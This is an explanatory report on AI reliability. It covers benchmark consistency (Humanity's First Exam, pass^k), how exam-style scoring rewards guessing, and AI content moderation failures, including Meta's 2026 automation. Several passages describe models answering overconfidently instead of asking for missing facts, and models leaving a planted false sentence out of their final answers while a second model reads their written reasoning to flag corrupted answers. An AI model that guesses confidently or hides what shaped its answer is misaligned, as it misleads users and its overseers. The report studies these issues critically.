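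That question comes from a Google benchmark of easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) attributes 73 percent of the wrong answers on it to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks the errors down: misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23 percent.

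The figures imply that the error rate was at least about twice as high on questions with images as on those without, so the number of image questions (316 of 544, or 58 percent) explains only part of their share of the errors. Weak perception is therefore a well-supported cause of mistakes with scans and photographs, but it can't explain mistakes on the many medical and legal tests that contain only text.

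### Answering when it would be better to ask

Most exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A candidate who is 30 percent sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from giving it and none from leaving a blank, so guessing is always the better strategy. If developers score a model's practice answers in the same way, training will reinforce guessing but never a clarifying question such as "Is she pregnant?"

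Penalizing errors would change this. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of three points, when it is more than 75 percent sure.

The marking of medical questions with missing images shows the problem, because GPT-5 scored far higher by answering anyway than GPT-4o did by declining.

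Scoring of this kind may plausibly make models overconfident, but that experiment doesn't establish it, because it tested finished models and did not compare ways of training them. GPT-4o's refusals also show that a model trained largely on exam-like tasks and human ratings can decline to answer. Overconfidence does the most harm when the deciding fact is not in the text, as often happens in content moderation.

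### Where written reasoning helps

Writing out its reasoning before answering helps a model with some of these problems more than others. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared models with and without this reasoning across 36 model-benchmark pairs. Reasoning raised accuracy in 27 pairs when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. The gains therefore came mostly from better use of the question rather than cleverer guessing. This fits Bedi and colleagues' finding that reasoning models lost the least accuracy when "None of the other answers" replaced the right option.

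Reasoning is a less dependable defence against false text. Zhou and colleagues found that more reasoning protected some commercial models but not others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, had the best accuracy on the unaltered questions, at 83.5 percent, but adding one false sentence made it miss 65.0 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. GPT-5.4, on a medium setting, scored 81.3 percent on the unaltered questions and missed 36.1 percent of those it had answered correctly once the false sentence was added.

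One reason is that a false claim can shape the model's reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad studied 40 cases in which the small DeepSeek model chose the wrong answer suggested by a planted false sentence, but didn't mention that sentence in its reasoning. They cut off the reasoning at several points, attached the first part to the original question without the false sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining tendency to choose the wrong answer had to come from the partial reasoning.

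The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50 percent about a third of the way through the analysis when the model was given fabricated evidence, and almost three quarters of the way through when it was given a bare assertion. False evidence therefore seems to distort the analysis early, while an assertion acts closer to the conclusion. The point about assertions is less certain, because models may also settle on an answer late in ordinary cases, and the experiment included none for comparison.

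The working does at least make outside influence easier to spot. The two open models mentioned the planted sentence in their working in 81 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of sentence, while the final responses of all three models mentioned it in 7 to 90 percent. A second model that read gpt-oss-120b's working caught 78 percent of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound ones. The best detection rate from final responses was 32 percent. Both results are probably better than they would be on new data, because Linzmayer and Elhadad developed the second model's instructions from the same data. But users of the leading commercial models usually can't see the full working.

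Kelly and colleagues report that extra reasoning improved models' performance far less on visual perception than on text and symbols, which makes sense if a model has already misread the image before it starts reasoning.

### Right once and right every time

A model can also get a question right on one try and wrong on the next with no change to the prompt. Researchers use three measures to describe this:

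- pass@1 is the chance that a model is right on a single try.
- pass@k is the chance that it is right at least once in k tries.
- pass^k is the chance that it is right on all k tries.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k tries succeed (pass^k) is p^k. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four tries, but it will succeed in all four only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97^4).

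The right measure depends on the use. A mathematician with software that checks proofs needs only one success and can throw away the failures, so pass@k is appropriate. A patient who asks about a drug interaction usually has no such check, and a clinic that relies on a model needs it to be right every time the question is asked.

The calculation assumes that the model has the same 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly. The table compares three imaginary models that all average 97 percent on a test of 100 questions.

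| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 percent chance on every question | 97% | almost 100% | 88.5% |
| Always right on 94 questions, 50 percent chance on six | 97% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Always right on 97 questions, always wrong on three | 97% | 97% | 97% |

For the same average score, a model's pass^4 is higher the more its errors cluster on particular questions. So 88.5 percent is the worst case for four tries at the same questions. The third model is perfectly consistent, but that means it gets the same three questions wrong on every try.

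In practice, errors do cluster on particular questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 questions from a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, ten times each. On more than half of the questions, a model was either wrong or right on practically every try. Kim, Gu and colleagues found the same tendency in maths problems built from templates. Three models, including gpt-oss-20b, failed systematically on some of the problems, and by concentrating on the failure-prone versions, the researchers could measure rare errors with up to 156 times fewer runs.

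Clustering also helps explain why a small change can have a large effect on one question and none on another. Suppose a model has a 55 percent chance of answering one question correctly and a 99 percent chance on a second, and a stray sentence divides the odds of the right answer by about 2.7 on both. The first drops to 31 percent and the second only to 97 percent. A model will get a high and stable score on an exam made up mostly of questions like the second, even though small changes can easily change its answers to the rest. The results from *MedMisBench* are consistent with this. One false sentence overturned 46.4 percent of right answers on MedQA, where models are strong, and 74.9 percent on a much harder set of expert questions.

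The wording of a prompt partly determines which questions are near the tipping point. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave small models the same questions with four versions of the instructions and four orders of the options. They found that at least a third of the apparent differences in difficulty came from the wording and the order, so a single combination was a poor guide to how hard a question was for a model. Adding two solved examples to the prompt reversed some of the models' rankings. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B without examples and 16.6 points ahead with them. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading ones. But repeating an identical prompt misses some of a model's inconsistency.

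### Humanity's First Exam

Google released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to test both kinds of consistency with easy questions. Its 544 questions cover 20 basic skills and form 136 families, of which 57 use only text and 79 include images. Each family has a starting question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

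The strictest measure is family pass^4. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, or 16 right answers in total. The models actually answered each question six times. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six tries is to take all 15 possible sets of four and find the share without an error. One mistake leaves only five such sets, so if Kelly and colleagues used this method, a single mistake cut a question's score to a third.

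Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries and scored 100 percent on the lenient family measure, which requires only one success in four tries. On the strict measure, family pass^4, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on family pass^4. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent.

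If errors were independent, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get 16 out of 16 only 61 percent of the time. The top five did much better than that, so their errors must have been heavily clustered. GPT-6.2 Astra's result works out to about ten failed families. If those families contained nearly all of its errors, it got roughly 29 percent of its answers wrong in them and hardly any wrong elsewhere.

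Inconsistency explains only part of the gap between the two scores. The family measure also requires a model to answer every question in a family correctly. A model that gave the same answers every time but missed 16 questions, each in a different family, would be right 97 percent of the time, yet it would fail 16 of the 136 families and score 88 percent.

The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested candidate starting questions on two models from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that people could do it without expertise, and that a failure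 by a leading model would look absurd. The first filter removed every question that all five models answered correctly each time, and a model is most likely to be consistent on those questions. This probably lowered the scores on single tries and widened the gap between those scores and family pass^4.

Comparisons between models are fairer because they all faced the same questions. But only one of the five models used for the filter came from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the filter slightly favored OpenAI, whose models took the top two places on single tries.

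People make mistakes on these questions too. At least three of four human raters got each starting question right, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8 percent, below the top five models. A person with that average whose errors were independent would get 16 out of 16 only 21 percent of the time. Human errors presumably cluster as well, which would make the real figure higher, but we can't assume that people would score 100 percent on the strict measure.

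The exam provides much less evidence of weakness on text. At most 27 percent of the wrong answers came from the 228 text-only questions, which make up 42 percent of the exam. If the same split held for the top five models, they answered text questions correctly on about 98 percent of single tries, even though the filter had selected for difficulty. Much of the text portion also tests careful execution. Thirteen of its 57 families require models to obey strict formatting rules or prohibitions, and another eight require them to manipulate symbols by rule and ignore what the symbols mean. A model told to write a sentence without the letter "e" may understand the instruction and still use one by mistake.

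## Why is context hard for automated content moderation?

Automated moderation gets context wrong for two reasons. A system may misread information in the post, for example by treating a quoted insult as the writer's own. Or the post may not contain enough information to determine what it means, so nobody could judge it reliably from the text alone. Better models can fix the first problem, but the second requires information from outside the post.

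Unlike an exam question, a post often leaves out facts that a reader needs, such as who wrote it, who they were talking to or what came before. Even people who know all this may disagree about whether the post is hateful.

Missing information limits how accurate any reader can be. Suppose 100 people post the same five words, including a slur, and 60 are greeting a friend while 40 are attacking a stranger. A system that sees only the words must treat all 100 posts alike, so it will be wrong about at least 40, as would a person who saw only the words. If the system could also see the earlier messages, it might get nearly all the posts right.

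Some posts make sense only to readers with the right background knowledge. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tweet joking that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense.

### From word lists to written policies

Three posts could contain the same slur for a gay man. In the first, the writer directs it at a stranger and tells them to get out of town. In the second, the writer says that a man on a bus shouted it at their brother and nobody objected. In the third, the writer wishes a happy birthday to "my favourite [slur]".

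The simplest moderation systems compare each post with a list of banned words. Platforms relied on such lists and similar tools for years before Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content in 2017, according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part article by York and McSherry (2026) for the digital-rights group EFF. A word list flags all three posts, as well as posts by British people who use the same word for cigarettes, but it misses any attack that avoids the listed words.

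Trained classifiers came next. People label thousands of posts as hateful or harmless, and software adjusts a model until it predicts the labels well. The model gives each new post a score, and the platform sets the score at which it acts. Perspective API, a widely used service of this kind that is now being retired, scores text for qualities such as toxicity and attacks on identity. A classifier uses the surrounding words, so it may score the threat above the birthday greeting. But if most of the training posts with the slur were attacks, the word will raise all three scores.

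A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety or content policy, often to check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. One of the 14 harm categories in Meta's Llama Guard 3 is hate, which covers text that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race, so only the first post should break the rule. Google's ShieldGemma has a less clear policy. It prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so a friendly greeting that contains a racial slur could fall under either part.

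Platforms can also send each post to a general-purpose model together with a policy written in ordinary language. The policy might let people quote a slur to condemn it, and let members of the targeted group use it affectionately. Platforms can then change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining a classifier on new labelled examples.

A capable model can apply the first exception to the post about the bus because the text shows that the writer is reporting someone else's words. The birthday greeting is harder to judge because, under this policy, the answer depends on who wrote it, which the post doesn't show. It could be affection from a gay friend or bullying by classmates tormenting a boy they believe to be gay.

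### Quotation, mockery and code

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes that Jews are born greedy uses a stereotype, while someone who writes that this stereotype comes from medieval prejudice mentions it. The second is an example of counterspeech, which challenges hateful or false claims and often has to repeat them. Facebook and TikTok recognise counterspeech in their guidelines.

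The best-known measurements come from models that developers have long since replaced. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs of harmful statements and replies to them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23.4 percent of the replies to misinformation. When the task was only to decide whether a text was hateful, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 percent of the counterspeech and missed 20.0 percent of the real hate speech. Perspective's identity-attack score wrongly flagged 21.1 percent of the counterspeech and missed 33.3 percent of the real hate speech.

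Confusing use with mention probably caused many of the wrong flags. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 flagged 15.8 percent of the counterspeech it had misclassified as use, compared with 4.5 percent of that it had correctly classified as mention.

Gligorić and colleagues limited the models to one-letter answers, so they could not reason in writing first. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, asking the models to reason step by step substantially reduced these errors. Current reasoning models would therefore probably do better, since the texts contain what a reader needs to tell the two apart.

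Mockery can cause the same kind of error. In one post that Chance and colleagues collected, the writer imitates a neo-Nazi by stringing slurs together with "durr" noises, then condemns people who talk like that. Perspective's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. The difference was 0.70 for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once that used the British slang word for them. These are among the most extreme cases in the collection, so they don't show how common such errors are.

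The opposite error is to miss hate that avoids obvious words. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, an October 2026 submission from a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption is a minus sign, "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. The caption alone contains only a number and a drink, but a system that also processes the video has enough information to work out the meaning. CyberWell gives examples of such posts but no error rates.

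### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express solidarity or pride. In November 2026, Chance and Chang tested how well nine systems recognise this use (*Policy Over Purpose*, 2026). They used 300 posts from Chance and colleagues' collection, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, the slur against gay men). At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post.

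Four of the systems were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Chance and Chang paired these with four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and added Perspective as a baseline. They asked each system, where possible, whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Some guard models can only give a safety verdict, so they counted "unsafe" or "harmful" as "derogatory".

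They measured agreement with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two sets of labels match in a share p of cases and would match in a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). A system that matched the majority on 60 percent of posts, when chance would give 50 percent, would score 0.2. The systems' overall scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so the best agreed only slightly with the annotators and the worst did no better than chance.

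Systems built for moderation had no consistent advantage over general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but GPT-4o did marginally better than Omni-Moderation, and Llama Guard 3 practically tied with Llama 3. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful. It was right only 37 percent of the time, while always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent. However, WildGuard's developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

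Results also varied by slur. The table shows how much the annotators agreed with each other, how much the systems agreed with the majority, and how closely Perspective's scores matched what the annotators wanted. Perspective's gap is the average difference between its score and the share of annotators who would want the post reported. Annotators said whether they would want each post reported under two conditions, once assuming the author belonged to their community and once assuming the author did not.

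| Slur | Agreement among annotators on whether the use was reclaimed | Systems' agreement with the majority | Perspective's gap, author in the community | Perspective's gap, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | highest of the three | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | above or below zero, depending on the model family | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | zero or below for all except Llama 3 (0.04) | 0.42 | 0.14 |

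Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The agreement scores alone only weakly support this, because the systems did worst on the n-word, the slur that divided the annotators most. The annotators' agreement score for it was −0.03, which means they agreed no more than they would have by chance. Their majority vote was therefore close to random, and even an excellent reader would struggle to match it.

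Perspective's scores are better evidence. For posts containing the n-word, they were fairly close to what annotators wanted when the author wasn't Black, but far off when the author was. Perspective scored all of these posts at 0.40 or higher. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. So Chance and Chang are probably right that such systems remove more legitimate posts by Black users than by others, although 100 posts are too few to estimate how many more.

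Agreement was low partly because the annotators had information that the models lacked. When the annotators judged whether a slur was reclaimed, they were instructed to assume that the author belonged to the community. The models' basic instructions left this out, which probably mattered a great deal. When the same annotators assumed nothing about the author, 58.5 percent of their answers called the slur derogatory. With the assumption, the majority called about 59 percent of posts reclaimed. The first figure counts answers and the second counts posts, but together they suggest that many posts changed category once the annotators assumed the author was a member of the community.

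The scoring also has a flaw. Annotators could choose "neither" if a slur was not reclaimed, but Chance and Chang counted that answer as derogatory. A post about British cigarettes, or one that quotes a slur to condemn it, could therefore be grouped with derogatory posts, and a guard model that correctly called it safe would be marked wrong. This makes the agreement scores less reliable, but it can't explain why WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

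### Do better instructions help?

Chance and Chang also gave six of the systems fuller instructions. For most of them, these instructions defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. F1 scores for finding reclaimed uses rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. With the new instructions, only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat the 59 percent that a system would get by always answering "reclaimed".

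The models also explained their decisions differently. Before, they cited features of the post, such as emojis, or described the b-word as playful or affectionate. Afterwards, they mostly repeated terms from the definitions, such as "identity", "pride" and "camaraderie", whichever slur they were discussing. "Reclamatory", a word from the new instructions, even became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify their decisions more than how they make them.

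The only change to ShieldGemma was a sentence in its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it became more lenient in general. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts containing the n-word, the drops were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13.

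The conclusion is less secure for the other systems. A gain of up to 0.27 in F1 is a large change in decisions, and no common scale exists for comparing it with a change in vocabulary. The new instructions also supplied the missing fact about the author, which may explain some of the improvement. Testing the systems with that fact but without the definitions would show how much. Omni-Moderation's results need extra caution because Chance and Chang describe the system both as returning scores and as writing out labels and explanations.

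GPT-4o and most of the other systems date from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind the best models of late 2026. The results show how the tested systems, which some platforms may still use, treat reclaimed language, but not how well a current leading model would do.

### Adding information about the author

A 2026 competition tested a somewhat newer model and provided information about the people who wrote the posts. For *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) collected 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English that contained terms for LGBTQ+ people. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way. The ranking used the average of two F1 scores, one for reclaimed posts and one for the rest.

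Given only the posts, the best systems scored 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English. The best English system used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, with a database of reclaimed terms. Always answering "not reclaimed" in English would score about 0.48, so 0.64 is a modest result. Human annotators also agreed most in Italian (0.60), less in Spanish (0.30) and least in English (0.16).

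The high Italian score may come partly from shortcuts. The word "trans" appeared in 456 of the Italian test posts, and the annotators considered it reclaimed in only five of them. A system could get nearly all of those posts right by labeling every post that contains the word as not reclaimed.

In Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the author's profile biography. Of the 24 systems tested with and without it, including the organisers' baselines, 15 did worse with it and the largest gain was only 0.03, even though the author's identity matters so much to whether a slur is reclaimed. Teams blamed generic biographies such as "Music lover", which gave the system no useful information and distracted it from the post.

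In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried to extract the relevant context by having a language model judge from each user's post and biography whether the user seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained a second model on these judgments and combined it with a hate-speech model. In development tests, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while a simpler model scored 0.90 and 0.67. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

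Knowing who wrote a post can still help. The annotators in Chance and colleagues' study often changed their minds about reporting a post when they imagined a different author. But a short biography rarely contains the necessary fact. Platforms could look at a user's earlier posts and contacts instead, but they would then be guessing people's sexuality or race to moderate their speech. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that such profiling raises concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping. EFF recommends a less intrusive approach, in which users can appeal a removal they think is wrong, explain the context and get a decision from a human moderator.

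### Dialects

A system can also misjudge a harmless post because the post's dialect is unfamiliar. Earlier research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when the text didn't mention race. One likely cause is that the dialect makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major training collections, partly because developers' data-cleaning filters remove so much of it.

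Newer models still favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models would continue posts written in that dialect. All six preferred standard English, such as "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The test measures what the models predict people will write, so it is only indirect evidence of which posts they would flag.

### Rare hate in eight languages

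Most tests use collections with far more slurs and hate speech than a platform normally carries. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, drawn from everything posted publicly on Twitter on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet. On average, 0.29 percent were hateful.

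When hate is this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If 29 of 10,000 tweets are hateful, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest will flag about 26 hateful tweets and 199 harmless ones. Only about 12 percent of its flags will be right.

Tonneau and colleagues tested systems including Perspective, several open classifiers and GPT-5.1, a leading model when OpenAI released it in late 2025. None could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1 caught a high share of the hateful tweets, but very few of those it flagged were hateful. This is the best evidence on a fairly recent model, though the low share of correct flags partly reflects how rare hate is. GPT-5.1 also had no examples to learn from, and newer models may do better.

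Many of the trained classifiers' mistakes came from crude or aggressive tweets that did not target a protected group, and others came from tweets that quoted hate or depended on context. People also struggled to tell which tweets were hateful. In one set of 423 tweets that at least one annotator had called hateful, all three agreed on only 103.

Detection was especially poor in the non-European languages. It was also worse in English than in several other European languages, so a shortage of training text can't fully explain this. Poor labels may contribute in some languages. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found errors and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because the companies had hired too few speakers of those languages.

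The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at making final decisions. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores. At the average rate of hateful tweets, moderators who read only those high-scoring tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random. They could also open the conversation around a tweet, which would give them information the classifiers didn't have.

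## What has happened as platforms hand moderation to AI?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, handed much of its moderation to language models in 2026, and its automated systems made several conspicuous mistakes that year. The mistake with the clearest explanation came from software that monitors how accounts behave, and there is little public evidence that misread posts caused the others. Meta says its newer systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers. That may well be true, but the published figures are too limited for outsiders to check the claim.

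### Meta's plan

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, adding each system once it consistently outperformed existing methods. The company would rely less on outside vendors, but people would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta said that in early tests the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It said they also caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. One system recognised a hijacked account from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looks harmless on its own. Software is suited to detecting hijacked accounts because the evidence is already in the account data. Meta also said the systems could adapt to slang,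 code words and the meanings of emojis, but gave no test results for those harder tasks.

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could bring significant benefits if it met its goals, including fewer wrongful removals, but that it carried risks.

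The change came faster than "the next few years" suggests. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce. Some of those jobs were on the integrity teams, which deal with problems such as hate speech and disinformation, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). Meta was aiming for 90 percent or more in some categories by the end of the year. APC overstates this as a plan to automate 90 percent of all moderation.

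### The account bans

In July *The New York Times* reported on people who had lost their accounts and could not reach a human at Meta. Constantin (2026) retells several of the cases in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Camille Hanson and her husband ran a Portugal-based English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down and told her she could not request another review. It is unclear whether a system misread her posts or reacted to something else about the accounts.

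Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, the system may have identified it correctly but punished the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but she made no progress until the *Times* intervened.

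Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* had raised. If so, those bans are weak evidence about the newer language models and better evidence about appeals, since a wrongful ban does far more damage when nobody can reverse it. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The petition shows widespread frustration, but not how often the bans were wrong.

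### Three election cases

On 10 October the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied this and blamed technical errors. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta had over-enforced its fraud policies against Lula's advertising accounts and should have passed the matter to expert reviewers. The trigger for the fraud rules is not public, so it could have been the wording of an advert or something unrelated to content.

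One of the campaign's complaints did involve misread language. Meta's automatic translation had rendered "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") as "Flávio future president!!", which turned an insult into an endorsement. But the translation error did not remove anything.

Whether the errors were neutral is still disputed. Wallace cites a Brazilian newspaper's report that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Unequal results don't prove intent, because a faulty fraud filter will mostly affect whichever campaign's adverts happen to look more like scams. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally, and Lula won the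 runoff on 25 October.

Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a US anti-Trump protest group, for about 90 minutes on 17 October, during a national day of demonstrations. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, it said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, which resembled bot traffic (Business Standard, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*, 2026).

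Both explanations concern activity, not the meaning of a post. If the second is right, the software correctly detected automated browsing, and the mistake was suspending the account for it. Meta did not say who was operating the tool, and the coalition said the explanation did not "add up". An automated review found the error about an hour later and corrected it, although organisers waited longer to regain control of the account.

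Ten days later Instagram took down a page that Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida, was using to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time, a week before the election. The notice cited Meta's rules on "account integrity" (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). The page came back after an hour, but two days later Meta had given no public explanation (McMorris, 2026, *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page*). Wallace reported on 3 November that Meta had blamed an error in its systems, which doesn't establish whether the error involved the page's content.

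### Complaints from inside Meta

The most direct claim that Meta's AI misreads posts came from several of its own employees, who told *The Guardian* in November that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their account. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one employee said that highly nuanced cases had become much harder to resolve, even for people who knew someone at the company.

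The employees gave no error rate, and staff who handle complaints mostly see wrong decisions. But their description fits the independent tests in which hate-speech detectors did especially poorly in non-European languages. Meta's March announcement said the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages.

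### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta told *The Guardian* that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10 percent more actual violations. This comparison is a better answer to Meta's critics than any single case, because human reviewers make mistakes too, and a few bad decisions cannot show that AI is worse than the people it replaces.

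The figures are relative, however. Making 13 percent fewer mistakes means an error rate of 8.7 percent if human reviewers get 10 percent of decisions wrong, but 0.87 percent if they get 1 percent wrong. Meta had given the same two numbers to the *Financial Times* by June and to the *Times* in July, so the "latest tests" were either the same tests or new ones with identical results.

To check the comparison, outsiders would need to know how Meta chose the posts. A random sample of Facebook posts would contain very few violations, while a sample of posts that users had reported would contain many more. Outsiders would also need separate results for each language, since good performance in English could hide poor performance in Amharic or Bengali.

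Meta would also have to explain who decided the right answers. If its ordinary reviewers did, a model trained on their past decisions could score well by repeating their mistakes. A panel of experts who spoke the language and could see the whole conversation would provide a much better standard.

Finally, Meta would have to report the results on disputed posts separately. In an invented example, human reviewers make 70 mistakes on clear cases and 30 on disputed ones, such as satire and reclaimed slurs, while a model makes 47 and 40 on the same posts. The model makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall (87 instead of 100), but a third more on the posts where context matters most.

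Meta and its employees could therefore both be right. The number of decisions also matters, because a system that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions will make 74 percent more mistakes in total.

The Oversight Board has been asking for better figures since Brazil's 2022 election. It says Meta often cites how many accounts it has removed or adverts it has stored, but has not yet established public measures of how well its enforcement works. Mor writes in *Meta's Oversight Board's Report on AI* that an earlier report by the Board also recommended giving researchers access to relevant data.

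### A million posts

When violations are rare, as with the hateful tweets, even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the posts it removes. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 break the rules. Its system catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other posts.

| | Posts | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
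| Harmless | 995,000 | 9,950 | 985,050 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,700 | 985,300 |

The system removes 14,700 posts, of which 9,950, or 68 percent, are harmless, because harmless posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1. For 95 percent of removals to be correct, the system could remove only 250 harmless posts, or about one in every 4,000 harmless posts.

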